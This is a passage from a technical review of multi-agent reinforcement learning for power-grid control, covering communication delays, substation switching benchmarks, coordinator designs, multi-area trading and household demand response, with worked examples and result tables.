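*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast-Timescale Demand Response of Residential Loads* (2023) found a similar difference in simulated air conditioners that adjust their consumption to help balance the grid. Agents that aggregate their messages coped perfectly with temporary faults, while another type of agent depended on a stable communication structure. Designers may therefore have to trade tolerance of faults against the quality of learned messages, because keeping messages separate was one of the changes that improved those messages in traffic control.

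The StarCraft result is still weak evidence for power grids. The agents trained under the same outages, so the result is little evidence of how agents trained with perfect links would perform. Messages were also helpful but not essential in many of these games. On one map with five units a side, agents won 61% of games with messages and 47% without them. Failure is also more serious on a grid than in a game, because a controller that loses its inputs may push voltages out of limits within seconds.

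Wojtala and colleagues also trained agents to work without messages by having them imitate agents that could exchange messages, much as the UCSD controllers imitate OPF. In one task, three agents have to enter the same room at the same moment from corridors of different lengths. The agents that exchanged messages succeeded in 96% of attempts. Those trained to imitate them succeeded in 80% without messages, though results varied widely between training runs. Two other methods that use no messages in operation succeeded in at most 12%.

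Agents can also try to predict what a missing message would have contained. *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss* (2026) trains the predictor to be most accurate where the information matters most to the agents' decisions. This helped particularly when many messages were lost, but the tests involved at most four agents in simple simulated tasks. A simpler option is to substitute historical averages for the missing data. In the outages that Gao and colleagues simulated, performance suffered much more in the short term than in the long term.

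### Messages that arrive late

Delayed messages can be more dangerous than lost ones. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Distributed Cooperative Control of BESSs in AC and DC Hybrid Microgrid*, simulated six batteries whose controllers run remotely and exchange data with them through a cloud server. The controllers use fixed rules rather than learning. Each one adjusts its battery towards its neighbours' values, so that the batteries share the load and end up equally charged.

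Two links failed for 30 seconds, and then another failed for 40 seconds. The load changed during each outage, but neither outage had a significant effect. A delay of 500 milliseconds on every link caused small voltage oscillations and slowed convergence. At 1,000 milliseconds, the voltages diverged. Lower control gains (weaker responses to each deviation) restored stability but slowed convergence further.

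Zhang, Liu and Chen estimate the longest tolerable delay as

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines the gains with the pattern of links. If it were 2 per second, the limit would be about 790 milliseconds, between the two delays they tested. Halving all gains would double the limit to about 1,570 milliseconds. For comparison, they cite 15 milliseconds as the longest delay that standards tolerate in distribution automation.

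Suppose both inverters on the feeder use droop control with a slope of 20 and a step of 0.1, and a remote server processes all their readings, including each inverter's own. If the readings are seven updates old, the voltage swings still die out. If they are eight updates old, the swings grow, because the inverters keep absorbing reactive power long after the voltage has come down. With a slope of 10, the swings die out at delays of up to 26 updates, and with a slope of 5 they die out at any constant delay. However, a lower slope corrects the voltage less, so bus 2 settles at 1.045 with a slope of 5, compared with 1.02 with a slope of 20.

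The steeper controllers in this example become unstable even though they satisfy the step-size bound of Yuan and colleagues, which allows a step of up to 0.25. Yuan and colleagues extend their proof to cover errors, including communication delay, and show that the voltages move further from equilibrium only as the errors get larger. But a late reading is wrong by as much as the voltage has changed since it was taken, so growing swings produce growing errors. The extended proof therefore does not rule out divergence caused by delay.

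Delay matters most for fast control. PowerNet's agents act every 0.05 seconds, so a message 500 milliseconds late describes the grid as it was ten steps earlier. *Wide-area damping control*, which uses distant measurements to reduce swings between generators, is similarly sensitive. Controllers usually compensate for an estimated delay, but the estimate must be very accurate. *Communication-aware Wide-Area Damping Control using Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains a controller to limit the damage in the worst cases, without estimating the delay. On a simulated 68-bus grid, it did better than conventional compensation when the delay estimate was wrong.

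## Regional agents that switch and redispatch a transmission grid

Marchesini and colleagues built the MARL2GRID-TR benchmark with RTE, the operator of the French transmission grid. Agents in the benchmark act only once every five minutes, so a message that arrives half a second late does little harm. Their main difficulty is the number of possible actions. In one set of tasks, they use *topology control*, which relieves overloaded lines by switching lines or regrouping connections inside substations. A single large substation can have more than 65,000 possible arrangements. In the other set, they use *redispatching*, which changes the output of generators. Redispatching is easier to learn but costs money, while switching is almost free.

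The benchmark runs on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which was also the basis of the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions held between 2019 and 2023. Entrants wrote controllers that had to keep a simulated grid running while demand, wind and sunshine changed. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, note that all entries since the first competition have intervened only when a line is heavily loaded, and that several entries that used expert rules or brute-force search instead of reinforcement learning finished in the top three. MARL2GRID-TR divides control of the grid among several agents, whereas the competitions gave it to one.

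### How splitting a substation moves power

Every substation in Grid2Op has two buses, and each line, generator and load at the substation connects to one of them. Normally all of these elements share one bus. Moving some of them to the other bus splits the substation into two nodes, which changes the paths power can take.

Suppose a power station at A sends 150 MW to a town at C through a substation M. Lines a1 and a2 run from A to M, each with a reactance of 1. Lines c1 and c2 run from M to C, with reactances of 1 and 2. Every line has a limit of 95 MW. Power divides among parallel paths roughly in inverse proportion to their reactance, so a1 and a2 carry 75 MW each, c2 carries 50 MW, and c1 carries 100 MW, which is 5 MW over its limit.

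An agent at M can move a2 and c2 to the second bus. This creates two separate paths from A to C, with reactances of 2 and 3, which carry 90 and 60 MW respectively. The switch removes the overload without changing any generator's output, but the load on a1 rises from 75 to 90 MW. If a1 belonged to another agent's zone and had a limit of 80 MW, the agent at M would only have moved the overload to its neighbour.

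The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the number of connected elements $n$. Each element can be on either bus, which gives $2^n$ assignments. These form pairs that differ only in which bus has which name, so there are $2^{n-1}$ distinct configurations. One of them leaves all elements together, and the number of splits is therefore

$$2^{n-1}-1.$$

The four lines at M allow seven splits. Two relieve c1. Four leave one line alone on its bus, which takes that line out of use and overloads the line next to it. The last separates A from C and blacks out the town. A substation with four lines, two generators and a load has seven elements and 63 possible splits, and one with seventeen elements has 65,535.

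Some of these configurations can be ruled out in advance. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) excludes any configuration in which a generator or load is on a bus with no line. It also excludes those with only one line on a bus, because if that line failed, everything else on the bus would be cut off. These rules leave 25 of the 64 configurations for the substation with seven elements, including the unsplit one. Across the whole 14-substation grid, they reduce the number of actions from 178 to 73.

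### Grids, zones and rewards

MARL2GRID-TR has three grids. The table gives the number of agents for the switching tasks.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substations | 14 | 36 | 118 |
| Lines | 20 | 59 | 186 |
| Generators | 6 | 22 | 62 |
| Loads | 11 | 37 | 99 |
| Length of an episode | 28 days | 28 days | 7 days |
| Numbers in the full state | 473 | 1,266 | 4,460 |
| Agents | 3 | 4 | 11 |
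| Switching actions per agent | 55 to 89 | 77 to 65,642 | 52 to 65,706 |

Each agent controls a zone of substations that are strongly connected to one another and more weakly connected to the rest of the grid, which resembles how operators draw their control zones. The zones divide the actions very unevenly among the agents. On the large grid, one agent has about 90% of all switching actions, so dividing the grid hardly makes its choice easier.

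All three grids have planned maintenance, and the two larger ones also lose lines without warning. In each five-minute step, the simulator triggers any random faults, carries out the agents' actions and solves the power-flow equations. The episode ends early if the grid cannot meet demand or breaks into separate parts. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator leaves out very fast events and the details of protective equipment.

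Each agent can observe either the full state or only its own substations. With local observations, neighbouring agents share some data about the lines between them. On the small grid, the three agents' local observations contain 71, 49 and 83 numbers.

The agents share one reward. For switching, it is the sum of three terms: a bonus for every step the grid survives, a score for line loading that penalises overloads and disconnected lines, and a charge for losses and other operating costs. For redispatching, it is

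$$R = 1-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\rho_\ell,$$

where $L$ is the set of connected lines and $\rho_\ell$ is the load on line $\ell$ as a fraction of its limit. This reward is simple, but an average can hide an overload. Three lines at 70% of their limits earn 0.3, while two at 30% and one at 120% earn 0.4, although the overloaded line will soon disconnect.

The benchmark also has versions with explicit safety constraints, which apply to the team as a whole because one agent's action can cause a violation anywhere on the grid. One constraint forbids unmet demand and the separation of the grid into islands. The other limits the total number of line overloads and resulting disconnections in an episode. *Constrained MAPPO* handles them by putting a price $\lambda$ on violations:

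$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward of the joint policy $\pi$, $C$ is its expected total violations and $d$ is the permitted total. Training raises $\lambda$ while violations exceed $d$ and lowers it when they fall below $d$.

### Survival on two years of test data

Marchesini and colleagues measured *survival*, the average share of an episode that the grid stays in operation. Their tests covered two years of simulated data. For switching, they tested the full set of algorithms on the small grid only.

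| Controller | Switching, 14 substations | Redispatching, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Reconnect lines only | – | 0.34 |
| QPLEX | 0.04 | – |
| MASAC | – | 0.25 |
| MAPPO | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Single-agent PPO | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Constrained MAPPO, unmet demand and islands | 0.19 | – |
| Constrained MAPPO, overloads | 0.04 | – |

QPLEX, a more flexible relative of value decomposition networks, did much worse than doing nothing. MASAC, an actor-critic method that encourages exploration by rewarding agents for keeping their policies varied, did worse than a simple rule that reconnects lines whenever possible, even though its own set-up included that rule.

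MAPPO's switching agents kept more spare capacity on the lines than the other controllers did and changed the topology more than single-agent PPO did. The constrained agents tended to settle on a single change that added some capacity and kept the grid running for about a fifth of the episode.

The form of the constraints may explain part of their poor results. The limit on unmet demand and islands is zero, and the number of violations cannot be negative, so training can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it. The penalty may eventually outweigh the reward. Overloads add up over the whole episode, so a grid that fails on the first day has less time to accumulate them than one that survives for a month. This gives the agents an incentive to let the grid fail early, which works against the survival bonus.

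### Why switching fails on the large grid

On the 118-substation grid, MAPPO's switching agents survived for only a few steps. Marchesini and colleagues give four reasons.

- **Exploration.** Useful sequences of switching actions are extremely rare among tens of thousands of options, so agents seldom find one by chance.
- **Coordination between zones.** An action that adds spare capacity in one zone often overloads a distant line in another. They did not see this problem on the small grid.
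- **Credit assignment.** This is especially hard because each agent observes only its own part of the grid, and penalties for overloads are shared and often arrive late.
- **Lasting consequences.** After a switching action, a waiting period can prevent the agent from reversing it, and an overload can trip further lines in the meantime. Early random actions often leave the grid beyond recovery.

The coordination problem can arise at substation M, where the agent relieved c1 by adding load to a1. If a1 trips several steps later in a neighbour's zone, the agent at M may never observe the trip, yet the whole team receives the penalty. The neighbour may then learn to avoid whatever it was doing at the time.

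A single agent would not necessarily do better. Marchesini and colleagues cite their own earlier benchmark, in which single-agent PPO also failed at the switching task on the large grid, even though it observed the whole grid.

They also tested an *idle heuristic*, a version of the rule from the L2RPN competitions that lets agents act only when a line is loaded above 90% of its limit. The simulator runs without intervention until then, which speeds up learning for a single agent by skipping long periods in which there is little to learn. On the small grid's switching task, however, the heuristic reduced MAPPO's survival during training from about 84% to about 20%.

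Their explanation is that the agents have fewer opportunities to practise together. Suppose two agents must choose the right action in the same step, one from 61 options and the other from 89. If both choose at random, they succeed about once in 5,400 attempts. That is about 1.5 times per 28-day episode if they can act at every step, but about once in 54 episodes if the heuristic leaves them only 100 steps per episode.

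This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the heuristic also gives a single agent less practice at sequences of actions. A team may have the additional problem that all its agents regain control at once, in an emergency, without knowing which of them should act. The two wind farms feeding one overloaded line face the same problem. The results below for designs with a coordinator support this second explanation.

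### Does decentralisation help?

Marchesini and colleagues base their claim that decentralisation helps on MAPPO's survival of 0.79 on the small grid, compared with 0.38 for PPO. But the two controllers differ in several ways besides decentralisation.

PPO did worse than MAPPO even though it observes the full state of 473 numbers, while each MAPPO agent observes only its own zone and some data about the lines to its neighbours. Training is centralised in both. PPO has more actions to learn about, since Zetto and colleagues count 203 switching actions for a single agent on this grid, while MAPPO's agents choose from 55 to 89 each. If PPO picks one of the 203 at each step, it can also change only one part of the grid at a time, while the three MAPPO agents can each make a change in the same step.

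Other studies have trained much better single agents on the same grid. Zetto and colleagues found that ordinary PPO survived for 40.3% of the episode, close to the result of Marchesini and colleagues, while a version with an adapted reward and supporting rules reached 91.8%. De Mol and colleagues' single PPO agent reached 83.6%, in tests where doing nothing achieved 18.9%. Their set-up included fewer actions, automatic reconnection of lines and a return to the original topology at night. The test episodes differ between studies, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. But 91.8% and 83.6% are both more than twice PPO's 38% in the benchmark, so PPO's low score there probably reflects its set-up more than any general weakness of central control.

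In redispatching on the large grid, dividing the task among several agents made learning faster but led to a worse final result. MAPPO was ahead of the single PPO agent after 3 million training steps, but PPO overtook it when training continued to about 10 million, and finished with 0.67 compared with 0.58. MAPPO's team was also only partly decentralised. Its zone agents controlled batteries and could cut the output of wind and solar farms, but another agent, which observed all 118 substations, set the output of the other generators across the entire grid.

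A fairer test of decentralisation would compare the team with one neural network that observes the whole grid and chooses one action per zone. Both would have the same actions, so any remaining difference in performance would come from what the agents observe and how they learn. The strongest single agent on the small grid uses *tree search* instead of PPO. Tree search simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing one, and Zetto and colleagues reported in August 2026 that it kept the grid running 98.43% of the time.

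### Designs that keep a coordinator

Grid2Op's usual rules allow a change at only one substation per step. If each substation has its own agent, something has to choose which agent acts at each step. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), an overview of the field, lists several designs that divide the decision this way to handle the large number of possible actions.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023), a fixed rule first determines whether action is needed. A learned policy then chooses a substation, and another policy or a search chooses its configuration.

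van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization*, gave each substation its own learned agent. A fixed rule called CAPA puts the substations with the most heavily loaded lines first, and their agents then act one after another. Each agent therefore has to leave the grid in a state that the next one can work with. In the version with centralised training, agent $i$ values the next state $s'$ as

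$$\hat V_i(s')=\sum_j p_{ij}\,V_j(s'),$$

where $V_j$ is agent $j$'s own estimate and $p_{ij}$ is how often agent $j$ has acted after agent $i$ in training. If agent 2 follows agent 1 in 70% of cases and values the state at 10, while agent 3 follows in 30% and values it at 5, agent 1 uses a value of 8.5.

The test grid had only five substations, three of them with agents. *The power of collaboration* (AIhub, 2023), an article by the same researchers, reports that linking the agents' values in this way gave better and more stable scores than independent learning. But de Mol and colleagues report that both PPO versions reached the best possible score on this grid, and that a single PPO agent reached it faster.

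De Mol and colleagues reversed the order of the decisions. Each regional agent, in practice one per substation, first proposes a configuration, and a coordinator then selects one of the proposals. They argue that a coordinator that chooses the substation first must predict what its agent will do, effectively solving both tasks at once.

Some regional agents are trained with PPO. Others are *greedy*, meaning they simulate each possible action one step ahead and propose the one that leaves the lowest load on the most heavily loaded line. The coordinator is either a version of CAPA or a policy trained with PPO. All designs act only when a line exceeds 95% of its limit. The table shows average survival on the 14-substation grid for the best training run of each design. In the harder version, one of four lines fails at random for four hours at a time.

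| Who proposes actions | Who selects one | No random outages | Random outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (do nothing) | – | 18.9% | 4.3% |
| One PPO agent for the whole grid | – | 83.6% | 6.4% |
| One greedy agent for the whole grid | – | 95.7% | 7.7% |
| Learned regional agents | CAPA | 19.0% | – |
| Greedy regional agents | CAPA | 84.8% | 7.4% |
| Learned regional agents | learned coordinator | 93.1% | 13.9% |
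| Greedy regional agents | learned coordinator | 97.4% | 11.5% |

With CAPA, the learned regional agents did no better than doing nothing, but a learned coordinator raised their survival to 93.1%. These agents also act only in emergencies, so the idle heuristic need not hurt a team. MAPPO with the idle heuristic and the regional agents with CAPA both survived for about a fifth of the episode, and neither team had learned to decide which agent should act.

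The benefit of having several learning agents is less clear. When the coordinator works with greedy regional agents, only the coordinator learns, which de Mol and colleagues note amounts to training a single agent. Yet this combination did best without outages. With outages, it did slightly worse than the fully learned team, but results varied a lot between episodes, and only two of the ten training runs with greedy agents finished because the amount of simulation made them slow. Even the fully learned team survived an average of only about four of the 28 days with outages.

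Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, assigned agents to lines instead of substations because the agents have to prevent line overloads. The small grid has 20 lines and therefore 20 agents, plus a learned manager that picks which one acts. All agents share a *graph neural network*, which combines the data for each line with data from the lines that meet it at a substation. Each agent receives only the network's output for its own line, which summarises the line's surroundings, instead of the full state of the grid.

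In ten test episodes, this system survived for 76% of the episode, compared with 8% for doing nothing. Survival fell to 10% without the graph network and to 23% without training on examples from an expert program. The expert program chooses actions by simulation and takes 2.56 seconds per decision, while the learned system takes 0.19 seconds. Fabrizio and colleagues compare survival only with doing nothing, so it is unclear how much quality the learned system loses for this speed, or whether line agents do better than substation agents.

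All of these designs still need central data. The regional agents of de Mol and colleagues each observe the entire grid, the manager of Fabrizio and colleagues needs line loads from across the grid, and CAPA has to compare substations across the network. The coordinator is also a single point of failure, because no agent acts until the coordinator selects it. Fabrizio and colleagues suggest several managers, each responsible for part of a large grid, with a fixed rule above them. That would recreate the problem of coordinating zones at a higher level.

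### Three areas that trade power

Neighbouring operators may not want to share all their data with a coordinator, especially forecasts with commercial value. Xi, Garcia and colleagues, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-area Power Exchange*, simulated three areas with three buses each that exchange power but keep most of their data private. Each area has an *operating agent* that controls its generators, batteries and flexible loads. Each line between two areas has an *interconnection agent* that sets the flow on it every hour. It observes only conditions at the two ends of the line, and each operating agent receives only the flows on the lines that connect to its own area.

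The interconnection agent's reward is minus the squared difference between the *marginal prices* at the two ends of the interconnection. The marginal price at each end is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. If the prices are $6 and $8, the reward is −4. Moving power from the cheaper area to the more expensive one brings the prices together. The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the prices are equal, and further trade would then save no money. During training, the interconnection agents change their policies more slowly than the operating agents, so that each area can adapt to nearly constant flows.

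Xi and colleagues compared the agents with two central controllers over 10,000 simulated days. One was an optimiser that re-solves the problem every hour and is given the probability distribution of forecast errors. The other was a single reinforcement-learning agent that is not given this distribution. The table shows the average cost per day and, in brackets, the excess over the optimiser's cost.

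| Load | Central optimiser | Central learning agent | Decentralised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% below normal | $83,084 | $84,471 (1.7%) | $85,617 (3.0%) |
| Normal | $92,587 | $94,252 (1.8%) | $96,171 (3.9%) |
| 5% above normal | $102,330 | $104,305 (1.9%) | $107,357 (4.9%) |

The central learning agent's disadvantage stays almost constant as load rises, but the additional disadvantage from decentralisation grows from 1.4 percentage points at low load to 3.0 at high load. Xi and colleagues suspect that shortages become more likely when the system has little spare capacity and each agent has only local information. If so, the disadvantage of decentralised control is largest when areas most need support from each other.

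The trained agents took 138 seconds for all 10,000 days, and the optimiser took 3,067 seconds. The optimiser took 22 times as long but still needed only about 0.3 seconds per day, so speed is no reason to avoid central optimisation on a nine-bus network. Speed could become a reason on a much larger network, which Xi and colleagues did not test.

Their model also makes trade easier than it is on a real grid, because agents can choose the flow on every line up to its limit. In an ordinary alternating-current network, flows follow from the reactances, as in the example of substation M. Operators can set the flow on an individual line only with special equipment, such as a direct-current link. Without it, an agreed exchange between two areas can also load the lines of a third area.

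## Households that coordinate through a shared signal

In the three-area model, a separate agent sets the flow on each line between two areas. A neighbourhood with hundreds of electric cars and heating systems has too many participants for this arrangement. Researchers have therefore tried implicit cooperation through a signal that every home observes, such as a price or a measure of congestion. A broadcast signal requires little communication and reveals little about any one household. However, if all homes respond to it in the same way at the same time, they can create a new peak in demand.

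### A hundred cars and one transformer

Suppose 100 homes share a transformer rated at 400 kW, and each home needs to charge a car at 7 kW for one hour during the night. Electricity costs 10, 11 and 12 pence per kilowatt-hour in the three available hours. The load is 700 kW if all the cars charge in the cheapest hour, but only about 233 kW in each hour if they spread evenly over the three.

The price alone can produce the peak. Charging in the cheapest hour saves each owner 7 pence compared with the next hour, and neither the price nor the home's own meter shows how heavily loaded the transformer is. The cheapest plan that stays within the limit has 57 cars charging in the first hour and 43 in the second. It costs only £3.01 more in total than charging every car in the first hour, but 43 owners each have to pay 7 pence more than their neighbours.

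Identical policies can produce the peak even when the price has no influence, because copies of one neural network choose the same hour when given the same inputs. Adding the transformer's limit to those inputs does not prevent the peak.

*Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) describes an "avalanche effect" in which homes that learn independently all charge their batteries in the same low-price period. If the price rises in response, the homes learn that this period has become expensive and may all move to the next one, which shifts the peak without reducing it.

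A shared penalty for overloading the transformer does not necessarily stop this. Suppose every home receives a penalty of 1 whenever the load exceeds 400 kW. If one home moves to another hour, the load falls from 700 to 693 kW and the penalty stays the same. At least 43 homes would have to move together to remove it. A penalty proportional to the overload works better because each home that moves cuts the overload by 7 kW, which lowers the penalty.

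The homes also need a reason to act differently from one another, and one option is chance. If each home picks one of the three hours at random, the load in any hour averages 233 kW with a standard deviation of 33 kW, and the transformer is overloaded on only about one night in a million. An approximate division is good enough here because there are a hundred small loads and the limit is generous. The two wind farms in the first section could not solve their problem this way, because exactly one of them had to act.

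Homes can also have index numbers that assign them to different hours, or receive slightly different price signals. Differences in cars' arrival times and their charge on arrival also help, but only if the policy uses this information.

Live information about the overload can make homes switch on and off together. If all 100 homes stop charging when they receive a congestion warning, the load drops to zero, the warning ends and they all start again. If each home instead stops with probability one half, the load falls to about 350 kW.

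Germany had a similar problem with a fixed rule that involved no learning. Many of its solar inverters were set to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Disconnecting some inverters helps when there is too much generation, but disconnecting them all at once is dangerous. For example, if generation exceeds demand by 1 gigawatt (GW) and 5 GW of solar power disconnects at the same frequency, the surplus becomes a shortage of 4 GW. To remove the common threshold, newer inverters were designed to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, and network operators had many older ones refitted.

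### Homes that learn from an all-knowing optimiser

*Centralised rehearsal of decentralised cooperation* (Charbonnier, Peng and colleagues, 2023) simulates groups of up to 30 homes. Each home has solar panels, electric heating, some appliances whose use can be delayed, and an electric car with a 39 kWh battery that can also supply power to the home or the grid.

The shared signal is the cost of grid electricity, which is the market price plus a charge of £70 per tonne of carbon emissions. If the price is 20 pence per kWh and each kWh causes 0.3 kg of emissions, the signal is 22.1 pence per kWh. All homes receive the same reward, which is the negative of the group's total cost for grid electricity, exports to the network and battery wear.

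Each agent chooses three numbers, one each for the battery, the heating and the flexible appliances. The simulator converts them into actions that are feasible for that home. A heating value of 0.5, for instance, means halfway between the least and the most heating that would keep the room within its temperature limits. The agents therefore cannot let a house get too cold or leave a car without enough charge for its next trip.

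Ordinary independent Q-learning saved less per home as the number of homes grew. Charbonnier and colleagues attribute this to the usual difficulties of learning alongside other learners and to the noise other homes add to the shared reward.

Charbonnier, Morstyn and McCulloch had proposed a remedy in *Scalable multi-agent reinforcement learning for distributed control of residential energy flexibility* (2022). For each simulated training day, a central optimiser calculates the best joint plan using complete information about every home, including future trips, weather and prices. Each agent then updates its value estimates as if it had carried out its own part of that plan. The other homes act sensibly and consistently in this data, so the agent learns which actions work alongside theirs, rather than alongside those of homes that are still experimenting.

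In operation, each home observes only the current cost of electricity. It can therefore learn only which action tended to work best in the optimiser's plans at a given cost, and cannot reproduce a plan that depended on tomorrow's weather or a neighbour's car.

Learning from the optimiser did not prevent the decline on its own. The agents also needed *marginal rewards*, a form of the difference rewards described in the first section. The simulator runs each step again with one home behaving inflexibly, for example by charging its car at once, and gives that home the difference in the group's reward:

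$$Q(s_i,a_i)\leftarrow Q(s_i,a_i)+\alpha\big[(r-r_{i,\text{default}})+\gamma V(s_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big].$$

If the group's cost is £10.00 with the home's chosen action and £10.40 with its default action, the home receives a reward of £0.40. The costs of the other 29 homes are the same in both simulations, so they mostly cancel out. With both the optimiser's data and marginal rewards, the agents coordinated well even in large groups.

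### A central critic made of small parts

The drawback is the amount of computation, since the optimisation becomes much harder with more homes and each home needs an additional simulation. Charbonnier and colleagues therefore adapted *FACMAC*, a method that uses a factored central critic. Each home has a small critic $Q_i$ that evaluates its own action from its own observations. A mixing network combines these values into one estimate for the group:

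$$Q_{\text{tot}}=g\big(s,\,Q_1(\tau_1,a_1),\dots,Q_n(\tau_n,a_n)\big).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is home $i$'s history and $s$ is the full state, which is available only during training. $g$ never decreases when any individual value increases. Training adjusts the homes' policies to raise $Q_{\text{tot}}$. In operation, each home uses only its own policy and the cost forecast for the next 24 hours.

Charbonnier and colleagues added *hysteretic learning*, in which an agent raises its estimate of an action's value faster than it lowers it. With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.02, an estimate of 4 rises to 4.1 when the result is better than expected by 1, but falls only to 3.98 when it is worse by 1. Because a bad result may be due to another home's experiment, the slower rate helps keep the agent from abandoning a useful action too quickly. This and a change to the neural network increased average savings,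 mainly by improving the worst results.

With 30 homes, the factored critic reduced the cost per home by an average of £49.84 a month, or 7.4%, compared with homes that charged their cars immediately and delayed no appliances. (The paper's conclusion gives £46.82 instead.) Lower energy bills accounted for £46.51 and lower emissions for £3.56, while battery wear and network charges rose by a few pence. A 7.4% saving implies that each home would cost about £670 a month without coordination. The weather, price and emissions data come from January 2021, so the savings may be much smaller in months with little heating.

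The agents that learned from the optimiser with marginal rewards saved about as much as those trained with the factored critic, but training took 38.9 times as long for 30 homes (roughly 7.5 hours compared with 12 minutes, according to the fitted curves). The older method did better with fewer than ten homes. Adding the optimiser's data to the factored critic's training brought no further benefit.

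### How much of this is coordination?

These savings do not show that the homes could avoid overloading the transformer. The simulated network has no transformer limit, and the homes' demand does not affect the market price. Apart from a term for grid losses, the group's cost is the sum of the homes' separate costs. Losses grow faster than the load, which gives the homes some reason to spread out their consumption, but most of the savings could come from each home moving its own consumption to cheaper hours.

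The decline of the independent learners is consistent with this. They had trouble learning what their own actions achieved, which can happen even when the homes' actions do not conflict. A useful comparison would be to train one home alone on its own costs and copy its policy to the other 29. If the savings were about the same, the group would have needed little coordination.

The factored critic also cannot represent the rule "charge now only if most of your neighbours do not", a limitation that matters for the transformer. Because $g$ never decreases in any $Q_i$, other homes' actions can change how strongly the critic encourages a home to charge at a particular hour, but cannot turn encouragement into discouragement. The critic could still support a fixed division in which different homes charge at different hours.

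The policy makes such a division difficult, at least as Charbonnier and colleagues describe it. All homes share one policy network, and its only input is the cost forecast, which is the same for everyone, so the network should give every home the same three numbers. Consumption still differs between homes because the same number has a different effect on a full battery, an empty one and a car that is away. However, the policy cannot treat two homes in the same situation differently.

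The paper leaves the effects on the local network to later research. Charbonnier's doctoral thesis, *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the coordination of residential energy flexibility* (2023), examines them in simulation. Cooperating homes made voltage deviations less likely even when their reward did not include voltage. When training also included voltage limits, deviations were 43.08% less likely than with uncoordinated homes, although some other costs rose. The journal version of *Centralised rehearsal of decentralised cooperation* also includes these limits.

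Charbonnier adds that the technical result is not enough without new market rules that reward all participants for cooperating. In the charging example, this could mean paying 43 owners at least 7 pence each to use the second hour. Without the payment, every owner has a reason to replace the cooperative policy with one that always charges in the cheapest hour.

### A local market without messages between agents

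Salazar-Peña and colleagues gave their agents separate rewards and many more signals. They simulated a *local energy market*, in which participants on one distribution network can trade with one another or with the network operator. The eight agents represent an industrial site, a hospital, a university, a shopping centre, a residential complex, an apartment building, a solar farm and a car park with solar generation. Only two are residential, and each represents a whole building or complex. The agents' capacities range from 75 to 180 kW, and all have batteries.

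Every hour, each agent chooses how much power to offer to buy or sell, and at what price. When two agents trade, the price is the average of their two offers. The network operator buys surplus power at a low price and sells power at a higher one, so both agents can gain by trading locally at a price in between. An episode lasts 24 hours, and the agents' forecasts can be wrong by up to 30%.

An agent observes 42 numbers. Sixteen describe its own situation, including its generation, demand, battery and profit. Another sixteen describe market conditions, such as the time of day, recent prices and the balance between local supply and demand. The last ten describe the whole system, including line congestion and a coordination score that equals 1 when purchases and sales match exactly.

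Salazar-Peña and colleagues compare these indicators to the scent trails of ants, which influence other ants without direct contact. The agents do not communicate with one another, but they depend on a central market platform that collects current data from all of them and broadcasts the results. For example, the platform calculates the grid balance from every agent's generation, demand and trades.

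The reward of agent $i$ is

$$R_i=R_{\text{base},i}\,(1+f_{\text{coop}}\,f_{\text{contrib},i})-\gamma_{\text{DSO},i}-\gamma_{\text{UD},i}.$$

The base reward includes profit and rewards the agent for reducing imbalance, using its equipment efficiently, trading locally and keeping the market stable. The factor $f_{\text{coop}}$ is higher when the system-wide indicators are good, and $f_{\text{contrib},i}$ measures the agent's own contribution to them. The last two terms are penalties for trading with the network operator and for unmet demand. If the base reward is 100, the two factors are 0.8 and 0.5 and the penalties total 10, the agent receives $100\times1.4-10=130$.

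### Results against the central benchmark

Salazar-Peña and colleagues compared three training schemes, shown in the table below. In the first, one controller observes everything and makes all decisions. The second is CTDE with a central critic, and the third is independent learning.

They combined each scheme with PPO, with *asynchronous PPO* (APPO) and with *soft actor-critic* (SAC). APPO collects experience from many simulations in parallel and corrects for some of it coming from slightly outdated policies. SAC, the basis of the MASAC method tested on the transmission grid, rewards varied behaviour. The table shows the average reward per episode.

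| Training scheme | PPO | APPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central training and control | 3,099 | 3,144 | 3,140 |
| CTDE | 3,005 | 3,097 | 3,158 |
| Decentralised training and control | 2,743 | 2,998 | 55 |

The paper's headline result is that decentralised APPO achieves 91.7% of the central benchmark's coordination quality. This figure does not match the coordination scores, which are 0.7 for the decentralised agents and 0.9 for the central controller. Even allowing for rounding, their ratio is at most 88%. The figure is close to the decentralised agents' *average* reward divided by the central controller's *best* reward. Comparing the two averages gives 95%, and the two best rewards 99%.

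The central benchmark is also a learned policy, so it does not show the best possible performance. SAC with CTDE achieved a slightly higher average reward than any of the central controllers. All experiments used the same random seed, so it is unclear whether differences of a few percent would appear again with other seeds.

The schemes differ more clearly in grid measurements than in rewards. The next table compares the best algorithm for each scheme. A positive balance means the neighbourhood has a surplus, and a negative one means it has to import power. The *root mean square*, which can be calculated from the two rows above it, combines the average balance with the fluctuations around it to show the typical size of the imbalance.

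| | Central (APPO) | CTDE (SAC) | Decentralised (APPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly balance | −4.5 kWh | +46.5 kWh | −58.0 kWh |
| Standard deviation | 57.4 kWh | 93.5 kWh | 39.1 kWh |
| Root mean square | 58 kWh | 104 kWh | 70 kWh |
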